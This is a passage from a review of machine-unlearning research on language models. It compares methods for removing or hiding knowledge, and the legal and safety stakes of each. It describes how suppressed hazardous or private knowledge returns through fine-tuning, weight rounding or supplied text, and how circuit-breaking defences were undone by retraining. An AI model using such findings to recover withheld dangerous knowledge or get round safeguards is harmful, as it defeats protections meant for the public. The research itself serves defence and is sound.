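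In the small network with two places to store a fact, the first version is a distance of 2 from the second, which stores the same fact. It is only about 1.41 from a network whose weights are all zero, which has lost the fact. Distance alone therefore doesn't show whether a network has lost something.

### Which weights move

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) argues that resistance to relearning depends on which weights change, and that an edit should affect weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) measures this using only the original and unlearned weights and some sample text.

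Let W be a weight in the original model, and let x_f and x_r be the typical sizes of the activation that it multiplies on forget text and retain text. The weight's importance for each set is

F = |W| · x_f / x_r

R = |W| · x_r / x_f

In practice, a tiny constant in the denominators prevents division by zero. Let D be the squared change in the weight after unlearning. FRAG compares the pattern of changes across all the weights with the two patterns of importance:

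FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The score is high if the edit is concentrated on weights that matter mainly for the forget set. Suppose there are two weights of size 1. The first multiplies an activation of 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second has the reverse.

| Edit | L2 distance | cos(F, D) | cos(R, D) | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight moves by 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.062 | 0.94 |
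| Both weights move by 1 | 1.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The second edit moves the model further, but only the first is selective.

The argument for FRAG comes from the way training changes weights. If a layer computes yᵢ = Σ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, the gradient of the loss L for one weight is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) · xⱼ

If a weight's input xⱼ is zero on all the retain text, the weight has no gradient during training on that text, so an edit to it stays in place. This argument weakens when the new training includes forgotten data, because that data activates the input again. The argument also applies only to small changes near the current weights, since training can alter earlier layers and change xⱼ.

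Few inputs are likely to be exactly zero on retained text. Chen and colleagues note that nearly every weight matters to some extent for both sets. They also relearn with AdamW, which can change a weight a lot even if its gradient is small. The argument fails more completely in knowledge graphs. Fazel and colleagues point out that no entity's list of numbers stays inactive there.

Chen and colleagues tested FRAG on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters that had unlearned parts of TOFU. They retrained the models on the forget set and retain set together, which is the harder case for their argument, and measured the rise in extraction strength. Models with higher FRAG scores tended to recover less. The rank correlation between FRAG score and the rise was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance.

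These figures include forget-retain pruning, which Chen and colleagues designed on the same principle as FRAG. The table shows the correlations for the 24 models that remain when this method is excluded.

| Models | L2 distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion parameters | +0.13 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.10 | −0.74 |

FRAG clearly predicted recovery better in this comparison, but it may not be good at ranking the usual fine-tuning methods against each other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it mainly separates selective edits from those that change nearly all the weights. Among the fine-tuning methods, when results are averaged across forget sets of different sizes, higher FRAG even tended to go with more recovery, not less. RMU had the highest average FRAG at both model sizes but also the largest recovery, with extraction strength rising by 0.64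 and 0.70. NPO had the lowest or joint-lowest FRAG and the smallest recovery, about 0.20 at both sizes.

They also added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, moving it almost as far from the original as their pruning method did. The model's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 percent, so it had forgotten very little. Further training didn't raise the accuracy because there was almost nothing to recover. The model's FRAG was 0.004, compared with 0.092 for the pruned model, but it would look robustly unlearned if judged only by distance and recovery.

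This is a good reason not to use distance alone as a test of unlearning. It is weaker evidence against Siddiqui and colleagues, who compared distances to explain differences in recovery and trained their noisy networks on the retain set afterwards. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because a selective edit can fail if it is too small. A decisive comparison would use models that had forgotten equally well before relearning, and would vary the size of the edit at a fixed selectivity, then its selectivity at a fixed size.

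## Methods designed to remove instead of hide

An unlearning method that starts from the trained weights and stops once the answers have changed tends to leave the structural information in place. To remove it, researchers have tried damaging the old network and rebuilding it, cutting out the weights that matter most for the material to be forgotten, and keeping the knowledge out during the original training. The last approach has given the most durable results so far, but it cannot be used on a model that has already been trained.

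### Same answers, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how much the starting weights matter by giving unlearning a perfect target. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the forget set. They also trained a retrained reference on the English alone. Then they used distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to copy the output probabilities of another (the teacher), with the loss

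L = KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

The reference model was the teacher for two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both trained to imitate the reference model on English and Korean text until their outputs almost matched.

The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, about eight million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the fastest relearning at each point in training. The student that had started from the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the reference learned it, while the student that had started from random weights was about as slow as the reference. The same happened with larger models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

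A better loss on the outputs may therefore not be enough to remove knowledge. The first student was trained to match a perfect target and almost did, but its weights still contained much of what it needed for Korean.

### Copying a suppressed model into a new network

In practice, a developer has no retrained reference to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed a model's ability in Korean or multiplication with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to give every token the same probability on forget text. They then trained a new network of the same design, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's outputs on the original training texts.

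Hidden structure doesn't easily pass to the student because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. After MaxEnt, the teacher's loss on Korean text rose from 3.47 to 12.38 per token, close to the 12.45 expected from guessing evenly among about 256,000 tokens. The teacher's outputs therefore contained almost no information about Korean for the student to copy, even if its weights still did. In the toy network with a closed gate, the output for fact B is 0 whether vB is 1 or −1, so a student trained on that output can't learn the value of vB.

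This can be stated with the mutual-information criterion. Let Y be the forgotten answer, θₛ the student's weights and O the teacher's outputs on the texts used for copying. If neither those texts nor the student's starting weights contain any information about the answer, then

I(θₛ; Y) ≤ I(O; Y)

The student can learn from the distillation texts as well as from the teacher. Lee and colleagues included Korean text in the distillation data, so the student may have picked up something about Korean from it, though the slow relearning suggests that it didn't pick up much. The suppression in the teacher also has to be thorough. A teacher that answers "I don't know" but still completes the right answer when given its beginning could pass that answer on to the student.

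With all three methods, the distilled models relearned much more slowly than the suppressed ones, and in some cases almost as slowly as the reference. RMU gave the weakest result on arithmetic, where the teacher itself was poor. The RMU teacher got 62 percent of additions and subtractions right, compared with 80 percent for the MaxEnt teacher, and 6.8 percent of multiplications and divisions, compared with 1.3 percent.

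The student needed as many training steps as the original model, so the method saves little computation compared with retraining. It does reduce labelling, because retraining requires someone to find all the unwanted text, whereas suppression used labels for less than 0.01 percent of the training data. Many developers already distil their large models into smaller ones, and for them the only extra work is the unlearning beforehand. However, Lee and colleagues tested only students of the same size as their teachers.

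### Partial damage with UNDO

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the suppressed model instead of replacing it. If θᵤ are the suppressed model's weights and N are random weights like those of a new network, the student starts from

θ′ = (1 − α)θᵤ + αβN

The operator chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much of the old weights to discard, and β to set the strength of the noise. With both at 1, the student is an entirely new network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 combined with a random value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.06 · 0.2 = 0.212. The student then copies the undamaged suppressed model until it reaches 95 percent of that model's performance on the retain set or has gone through the training data once.

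In this example, most of the change is shrinkage, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. Shrinking every weight by the same factor destroys no information, because anyone could scale the weights back up. So the removal must come mostly from the repair, which rebuilds the behavior the teacher shows and does not train the network to rebuild the rest.

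They measured robustness on a scale from 0, for a model that relearns like the suppressed one, to 1, for a model that relearns like the reference:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_reference − P_suppressed)

P is performance on the forget set after relearning. Suppose relearning brings accuracy on multiplication to 80 percent in the suppressed model, 20 percent in the reference model and 35 percent in the UNDO model. The robustness is then (35 − 80)/(20 − 80) = 0.75.

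More damage gave more robustness but required a longer repair. For Korean, robustness and computation rose roughly together, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent as much computation. Two earlier methods designed to resist relearning, SAM and RepNoise, lost much of their effect after extensive relearning.

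UNDO did less well on a finished model from another developer. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. They could afford to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of the amount used in the original training. The model's MMLU score depended heavily on α:

| α | MMLU after repair (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 55 |
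| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

At α = 0.6 the score was no better than guessing, so they used 0.25. This slowed relearning, but after accounting for the lost MMLU points, the trade-off was no better than with competing methods. They blame the short repair, which is plausible but untested. Repairing the small language model at α = 0.6 had taken about 35 percent of its training data, and the same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens.

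### Resetting and reinserting layers

EU-k resets and retrains some of a network's layers. This takes less compute than full retraining and destroys whatever information those layers held. But information in the other layers remains, so a developer has to know where the knowledge is stored. The image experiment by Jang and colleagues did not establish how much information EU-k removes.

In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) instead move layers between models. They argue that ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers", which mask the unwanted knowledge and also stop further training from reaching it. The toy network behaves this way, since closing its gate also stops further changes to the stored facts.

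Their method, KUnBR, first applies gradient difference to the whole model. It then estimates how much of the target knowledge each layer holds from the average size of its gradients on the forget set:

K = average of Σ |∂ℓ/∂θᵢ| over the forget set

where the sum covers all the weights θᵢ in that layer. The method groups neighbouring layers into blocks and selects the blocks with the highest totals. It puts each selected block into a copy of the original model, freezes the rest of that copy, and trains the block with gradient difference again. Finally it returns the block to the unlearned model. In the toy network, this would mean placing the stored facts behind the original gate, frozen at 1. The output could then fall only if the stored facts themselves became smaller.

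K measures sensitivity, not storage, so the gate in the toy network would score highly without storing any particular fact. Similarly, Guo and colleagues excluded the last two layers because they assumed the very large K there reflected the layers' role in producing the output. A block can also contain its own gate, in which case training could hide the knowledge inside the block.

They tested each unlearned model by training it on some of the forgotten facts and asking it about others, as Deeb and Roger had done. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3 8B before and after this relearning.

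| Forgotten facts | Original model | Gradient difference | RMU | NPO | KUnBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented birthdays | 99.3 | 64.9 → 80.2 | 36.3 → 88.5 | 71.3 → 78.3 | 36.9 → 43.9 |
| WMDP | 65.6 | 30.5 → 62.4 | 29.9 → 64.9 | 35.6 → 58.4 | 29.2 → 38.8 |
| Years of events | 63.2 | 25.9 → 68.3 | 24.2 → 68.3 | 26.5 → 67.7 | 25.9 → 36.0 |
| MMLU subjects | 54.7 | 35.0 → 57.6 | 24.8 → 49.0 | 31.2 → 38.8 | 16.5 → 28.0 |

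In most cases, relearning recovered much less knowledge after KUnBR than after the other methods, but some knowledge survived. On WMDP and the years of events, the relearned model's margin over guessing was roughly a third of the original model's. On the birthdays, the relearned model scored 43.9 percent, whereas a model that had never seen the tested birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent in Deeb and Roger's check.

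KUnBR's advantage was also less consistent on Zephyr-7B, where relearning brought accuracy on the birthdays to 47.1 percent after KUnBR and 46.5 percent after plain gradient difference. On the years of events, accuracy after relearning ranged from 15.2 to 50.0 percent, depending on the number of blocks and the share selected.

KUnBR took 17 minutes on one processor, compared with 20 for gradient difference. Its scores for reasoning, truthfulness and factual knowledge were similar to those of the better competing methods. But Guo and colleagues don't report the original model's scores on those tests, so it's unclear how much KUnBR lowered them.

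### Cutting out selected weights

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues turned the idea behind FRAG, their measure of whether an edit targets the right weights, into a method called forget-retain pruning. It uses the same importance scores, F for the forget set and R for the retain set. Within each row of a weight matrix, it ranks the weights W by these scores and by size, then computes

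S = rank(F) − β · rank(R) + λ · rank(|W|)

and sets the weights with the highest S to zero. The constants β and λ set how strongly the method protects the retain set and favours large weights. Suppose a row has two weights of equal size, the first important mainly for the forget set and the second mainly for the retain set. With β = 0.05, the first two terms give 2 − 0.05 = 1.95 for the first weight and 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 for the second, so the method removes the first. It usually removes 3 percent of the MLP weights and requires no training, only a few hundred sample texts.

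On Llama 3.2 1B, the strongest relearning test trained the model on the forget and retain sets of TOFU together. With β = 0, relearning raised the pruned model's extraction strength only from 0.055 to 0.104, averaged over three sizes of forget set. It raised the RMU model's from 0.105 to 0.742 and the retrained reference's from 0.064 to 0.071, so the pruned model came fairly close to the reference. But before relearning, the pruned model's utility was 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the reference.

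A model might also relearn badly just because it is damaged. To check this, Chen and colleagues compared versions of the two methods with nearly equal utility, around 0.52. Relearning raised extraction strength by 0.086 to 0.156 in the pruned models and by 0.279 to 0.486 in the RMU models. Lower utility therefore doesn't explain the whole difference.

Longer relearning gives a less favourable picture. This table shows extraction strength for a forget set of 20 authors, with β = 0.05.

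| Passes through the relearning data | Retrained reference | Pruning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.203 | 0.255 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.318 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

Even the reference model eventually learns the answers, since they are in the relearning data. The pruned model learned them much faster, which suggests that useful structure survived in the remaining weights. After ten passes, the pruned model was closer to the NPO model than to the reference.

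Pruning also damaged a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. It lowered the model's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 58.3 to 42.9 percent, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8 to 66.8. Further training on retained text did not restore the cybersecurity score. Chen and colleagues did not report results for this model on the harder test, in which the training data includes forgotten material.

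### Collapsing the features of forgotten images

For image classifiers, *One-Point Contraction* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the forgotten pictures indistinguishable inside the network. The paper first shows that 14 existing methods often leave those pictures' features well separated. A linear map, fitted only on other pictures, converted the unlearned network's features back into the original network's and restored accuracy on the forgotten pictures to within 5 to 15 percent of the original. The paper's own method adds a term to the training loss that pulls the features of every forgotten picture towards zero. This leaves almost no differences between them for the final layer to use, and the linear map no longer restores the answers.

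The method also slowed relearning. But Jung and colleagues report that the gradients on forgotten pictures shrink along with the features, so relearning may be slow only because training barely changes the weights. The earlier layers could still hold useful detectors.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Before training a model, a developer can remove the unwanted text from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for text related to biological threats. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

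The filter works in two stages. The first searches the training documents for technical terms that another language model extracted from the biology papers in WMDP's forget set. About 92 percent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier can then check the rest, so that harmless biology isn't removed along with hazardous biology. The whole process used less than 1 percent of the training computation.

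For both filtered models, the researchers used only the word list during the main training and dropped every document it flagged, 8.42 percent of the total. In the final stage, about a tenth of training, the stricter filter again dropped every flagged document (9.36 percent), while the other also used the classifier and dropped 4.96 percent.

A model can score 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on that version, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

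They then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the hazardous biology papers. The models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had failed within several hundred. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, as expected if they had no knowledge to recover. However, the unfiltered model answered only about 50 percent of the biology questions correctly, so the filtering had limited knowledge to keep out.

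O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data, but saw no clear benefit over filtering alone. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text could be easier to prompt into writing it in some tests.

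### Steering knowledge into removable weights

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposes a way to use text that a filter would discard and limit the damage from text that a filter would miss. During training, the method multiplies the gradients from each example by a mask, usually of zeros and ones, that determines which parts of the network the example can change. The developer can direct what the network learns about one subject into a small region, then delete that region after training.

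Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version at Anthropic called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It divides the weights into a small group θ_f for the unwanted subject and the remainder θ_r. For an example labelled as unwanted, only the small group changes:

θ_f ← θ_f − η∇ℓ, while θ_r stays the same

For an example labelled as wanted, the network runs with θ_f set to zero and only θ_r changes, so the network learns to work without θ_f. Training on examples without a clear label updates both θ_f and θ_r as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets θ_f to zero.

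The earlier version blocks gradients as they pass through the activations, which also distorts the gradients for other weights and still lets some gradients through. SGTM first calculates all the gradients normally, then discards those for weights that the example shouldn't change.

The main advantage appears when labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as unwanted. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After they deleted θ_f, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. Once training on labelled examples has stored some Spanish in θ_f, unlabelled Spanish text seems to change mainly those weights too. Leakage was lower in larger models, but this model, with only 64 million parameters, was the largest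 in the comparison.

They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and treated articles on biology, 3.7 percent of the text, as unwanted. The small group consisted of one attention component out of 32 and 64 MLP neurons out of 4,096 in each layer. They then measured how much relearning brought the model's loss on biology back to that of a model trained on everything:

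| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM performed as well on general topics as an ordinary model trained with about 5 percent less computation. For medicine, chemistry and the environment, the equivalent reduction was 38 percent, compared with 7 percent for filtering out biology alone and 67 percent for the stricter filter. SGTM therefore kept more of the related knowledge than strict filtering while resisting relearning equally well. Part of this resistance may come from SGTM being a less capable model. In the later stages of relearning, it behaved like a model trained with the biology-only filter and stopped early to match SGTM's general performance.

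These models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. In 2026, Wybitul and colleagues used similar routing in their study of damage to retained knowledge.

### Cost, utility and durability compared

The relearning tests differ too much to rank the methods by a single number. For example, Lee, Chen and Shilov and their colleagues trained directly on the forgotten material, while Guo and colleagues tested facts that the relearning data left out. The table compares the methods' requirements and strongest results.

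| Method | Finished model? | Cost | Utility lost | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation into a new network | Yes | About a full training run | Depends on the teacher | Sometimes close to the retrained reference |
| UNDO | Yes | 60–80% of retraining at full strength | About 5 MMLU points on Gemma 2 2B at a weak setting | Matches the reference in small models |
| EU-k | Yes | Retraining the reset layers | Depends on the layers | Unclear |
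| KUnBR | Yes | 17 minutes for Llama 3 8B | Not measured against the original | Much better than gradient difference in most tests |
| Forget-retain pruning | Yes | A few hundred sample texts | About a third on TOFU; 12 MMLU points on a 14B model | Strong at first, weak after ten passes |
| Data filtering | No | Under 1% extra computation during training | None found in unrelated subjects | 10,000 steps |
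| SGTM | No | About 5% on general topics | More on related subjects | Similar to strict filtering |

SISA and exact replay also remove data reliably, but like filtering and SGTM they need preparation before or during training. Among the methods for finished models, those that use little compute leave a measurable amount of information behind, and distillation approaches the reference only when it uses a large share of the compute needed to train the reference. KUnBR has the best combination of low compute and resistance on models of ordinary size, but its results vary too much between settings to count as reliable removal.

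### Information in the prompt

A model that lacks certain knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biology papers and asked them with and without the paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still understand a scientific text and draw an answer from it. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM. Distillation and pruning have no obvious way to avoid this either, since even a model perfectly retrained without the knowledge could use it when supplied.

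Filtered models can still use hazardous text that appears in their prompt. This matters most for models that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could often find the material without the model. Preventing this use requires suppression as well as removal. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text become perpendicular to what they were before. The filtered models then largely failed to answer even when the prompt included the abstract. But further training on hazardous text undid this protection, and no combination of defences they tested withstood both that training and the abstract together.

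## When hiding is enough and when removal is required

Hiding knowledge takes much less work than removing it from a trained model, and it may be enough for some purposes. Whether it is enough depends on what the person asking for unlearning wants to prevent and who can access the model's weights.

### Hosted and downloadable models

When a company hosts a model on its own servers, customers send it text and get text back. The company can check every question and answer, tighten its filters at any time and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer, and the company loses these controls.

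| What an outsider can do | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Yes, through the company's filters | Yes, without filters |
| Round the weights to fewer bits | No | Yes |
| Train the model further | Only if the company offers this | Yes |
| Read or change activations | No | Yes |
| Keep using an old version | Only while the company runs it | Yes |

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. A customer could then bring back hidden answers without seeing the weights, although the company could inspect the training data first. Anyone who steals a hosted model's weights can do everything in the last column.

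### Deletion requests

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure. As *SoK* summarises it, people can ask a company to delete their personal data if the company no longer needs it, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent they have since withdrawn. A company that made the data public must also take reasonable technical steps to inform others who process it. Article 17 doesn't mention neural networks, so it leaves open what the company must do about a model it has already trained on the data.

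The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national regulators consistent, addressed part of this question in December 2024 in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The opinion is guidance for those regulators, not a court ruling. According to the EDPB, personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them, and it doesn't matter that the data are encoded as numbers, as long as someone can extract them.

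The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. If a model passes, the GDPR doesn't apply to its use unless that use involves other personal data.

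An output filter helps with only half of this test. The EDPB notes that such measures may make data harder to obtain through queries while leaving unchanged what someone with direct access can extract. In the toy network, closing the gate would block the queries but leave the stored values in place.

Regulators may demand less of an internal model that only employees can use than of a public one, which unknown people may probe with unknown methods. A hosted chatbot falls in between because the public can query it but only the company can reach the weights. Suppression combined with good security might therefore pass the test for a hosted model. Suppression in a downloadable model would have to survive whatever people commonly do with weights. Many users round them to 4 bits to fit a model on a smaller computer, so it would be hard to argue that rounding is an unlikely way to recover the information.

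Relearning is a less certain case because it takes more effort, and someone looking for a deleted medical record may have no similar records to train on. In some experiments, though, unrelated text was enough. The EDPB's examples of tests include membership inference and the reconstruction of training data, but not relearning or rounding. The list is open-ended, and the EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that kind of attack. A regulator could therefore ask for a relearning test, but the opinion doesn't require one.

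The EDPB mentions unlearning in its discussion of "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company process personal data without consent unless people's rights outweigh the company's interest. Extra safeguards can help the company pass this balancing test. The EDPB's examples include output filters, training techniques that try to "remove or suppress personal data", and a procedure for people to report memorised data so that the company can try unlearning. But it describes these safeguards as going beyond what the law requires. Suppression can therefore count in a company's favour without fulfilling an erasure request under Article 17. The EDPB doesn't define what would count as erasing data from weights.

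If a company trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators can order it to erase that data or, where that isn't possible, the whole training dataset or the model itself. The order has to be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether retraining would solve the problem and is technically and financially feasible.

The legal test also differs from the retraining standard. The GDPR protects information about a person, while the (ε, δ) definition concerns the influence of particular examples. A hospital's model might still predict a disease slightly better because of a deleted record, which would fail exact unlearning but reveal nothing about the patient. A model retrained without the record could still have learned the patient's diagnosis from a newspaper article. The model would have exactly unlearned the record, but the patient might have a separate claim about the article.

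Publishing the weights also makes it harder to delete data. The EDPB notes that a developer that erases data may have to notify companies that use its model, but the developer can't notify people who downloaded the weights anonymously. When a second company takes over a model, the EDPB takes into account filters and access limits that this company "cannot circumvent or influence". Anyone who runs downloaded weights can usually leave the filters out.

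### Copyright claims

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions, one week apart, about whether a model's weights contained copies of the works used to train it.

The Munich case was between OpenAI and GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court treated a language model's memorisation of song lyrics as reproduction under copyright law. An exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data, but not the training itself. Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) explains that the court found one act of reproduction when the model stored the lyrics and another when it produced them in response to simple prompts. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds that the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores the lyrics as probability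 values. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion and argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the United Kingdom. The High Court judge rejected this argument because the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025) and reflect only patterns learned during training. The court did accept that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy.

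The two rulings conflict less on the facts than they seem to. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Getty had not claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs, whereas GEMA had evidence that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics. A network can memorise some works and not others, so each court could be right about the model it considered.

The Munich court followed its earlier approach on 31 July 2026 in a case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model with JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some detail but still contain the work. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the court ordered Suno to stop storing six songs as parameters in the model and to stop offering that model in Germany.

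Both 2025 rulings face appeals. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) noted in August that GEMA v OpenAI was under appeal. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, when a judge said the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

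The EU's highest court may not settle the question soon either. In Like Company v Google, a Hungarian court asked it whether training a language model on news articles infringes a publisher's right of reproduction. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice isn't binding, recommended that the EU court not answer. According to the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), his reasons were that there was no evidence Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and that the publisher's right covers "online use", which training isn't. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) still discusses the trained model, under a heading that says training involves acts of reproduction.

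None of these cases decided what happens when a developer has tried to unlearn a work. On the Munich court's reasoning, an output filter would prevent reproduction in the output but not in the weights, where the lyrics would remain. Suppression inside the weights is harder to judge. The evidence that the model stored the lyrics was that it produced them, so GEMA would need other evidence if an unlearned model no longer did.

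Recovery tests could provide evidence that an unlearned model still contains a text. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, rounding the weights of an unlearned model brought back much of its word-for-word copying of the Harry Potter novels. A court would have to decide whether text that reappears only after such a change was in the model all along. The comparison with a JPEG suggests that it was, since a JPEG also needs decoding before the picture is visible. But the software that decodes a JPEG contains none of the picture, whereas the data used in a relearning test may contain part of the missing text. Rounding adds no text, so it would provide cleaner evidence than relearning. Either test would need a reference model as a control.

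In the London appeal, Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy. If the Court of Appeal agrees, a model's legal status may depend more on how the developer made it than on what its weights contain, and even perfect removal after training might not help. Retraining without the photographs would probably help, because it makes a new model.

Under the Munich rulings, a company that hosts its model has more options than one that offers it for download. Reed Smith, another law firm, describes the infringement in the Suno case as memorisation in models on German servers. A company could move its servers abroad, though the order against Suno also covers offering the model in Germany. Each download of a model copies its weights to a computer that the developer doesn't control. If the weights contain a song, each copy could be a further reproduction.

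Some musicians' advocates don't trust promises of later removal. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, Houghton (2026) quotes Chris Castle of the website MusicTechPolicy, who warns that a contract to remove works from future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them. Houghton advises musicians to insist on consent and payment before training. That advice serves the musicians' interests, but the relearning experiments also give technical reason to doubt later removal.

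### Dangerous knowledge

The aim of unlearning dangerous knowledge is to stop people from getting help with something like a biological weapon, so what matters is what a user can obtain from the model. Nobody has a right to have particular data erased in this case. *SoK* suggests that filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppressing the outputs.

Hiding dangerous knowledge is reasonable for a hosted model. The company can block a request, notice when a user keeps rewording it, and fix a weakness for all users at once. It can also give a vetted biologist fuller access, which isn't possible if the knowledge is gone from the weights. But a filter has to work every time, since a user who obtains a dangerous method once can keep it.

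Suppressing knowledge in a downloadable model offers little protection against someone willing to train the model further. Relearning brought back most of the forgotten answers in Deeb and Roger's experiments, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, resisted it for much longer. The developer also can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded. If the knowledge is dangerous enough to withhold, a developer who plans to publish the weights should keep it out of the training data, or at least test before release how easily the model relearns it.

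A model with dangerous knowledge removed can still work with dangerous text that a user supplies, so a hosted service may also need a filter.

Developers also have to decide how much of a dangerous topic to cover. *Position* gives the example of bomb-making, where a developer could block only step-by-step instructions or much of the related chemistry as well. A company that hosts its model can change a filter the next day if it blocks too much or too little, but restoring useful chemistry after removal means training the model again.

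### The case for suppression and the reply

Supporters of suppression argue that exposure is the main risk in many services, so a service prevents the harm if users can't obtain a private address, a copyrighted passage or unsafe instructions, even if the model's weights still contain them. Suppression also takes little compute and usually damages other abilities less than removal does. A filter can also block answers that the model could still produce after retraining or retrieve from the web.

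According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts involved. This ended one part of the dispute without changing what the model had learned, but the court did not rule that blocking is enough.

Yoon, Jun and No accept much of this argument in *Position*, calling non-disclosure "a valuable and often sufficient objective" when the goal is only to control outputs. But they object that a developer tests this control with particular prompts, and other prompts may still draw out the information. In the Microsoft study, for example, adversarial questions still drew leaks from models with near-perfect forget quality. Those models had no output filter, however, so the study doesn't show how well a service that combines suppression with filtering would prevent leaks.

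A filter can also create a privacy problem. To block a patient's name, the company has to keep the name or something derived from it, so it still stores data about a person who asked for their data to be deleted.

The objection is strongest when training data have given a model a general skill. *Position* describes a developer who trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. If the model refuses to answer those problems, it passes a test of its outputs, but it may still be better at mathematics because of the solutions. No filter on the original problems can remove that advantage. To match a model retrained without the solutions, it would have to lose whatever skill came only from the unauthorised data.

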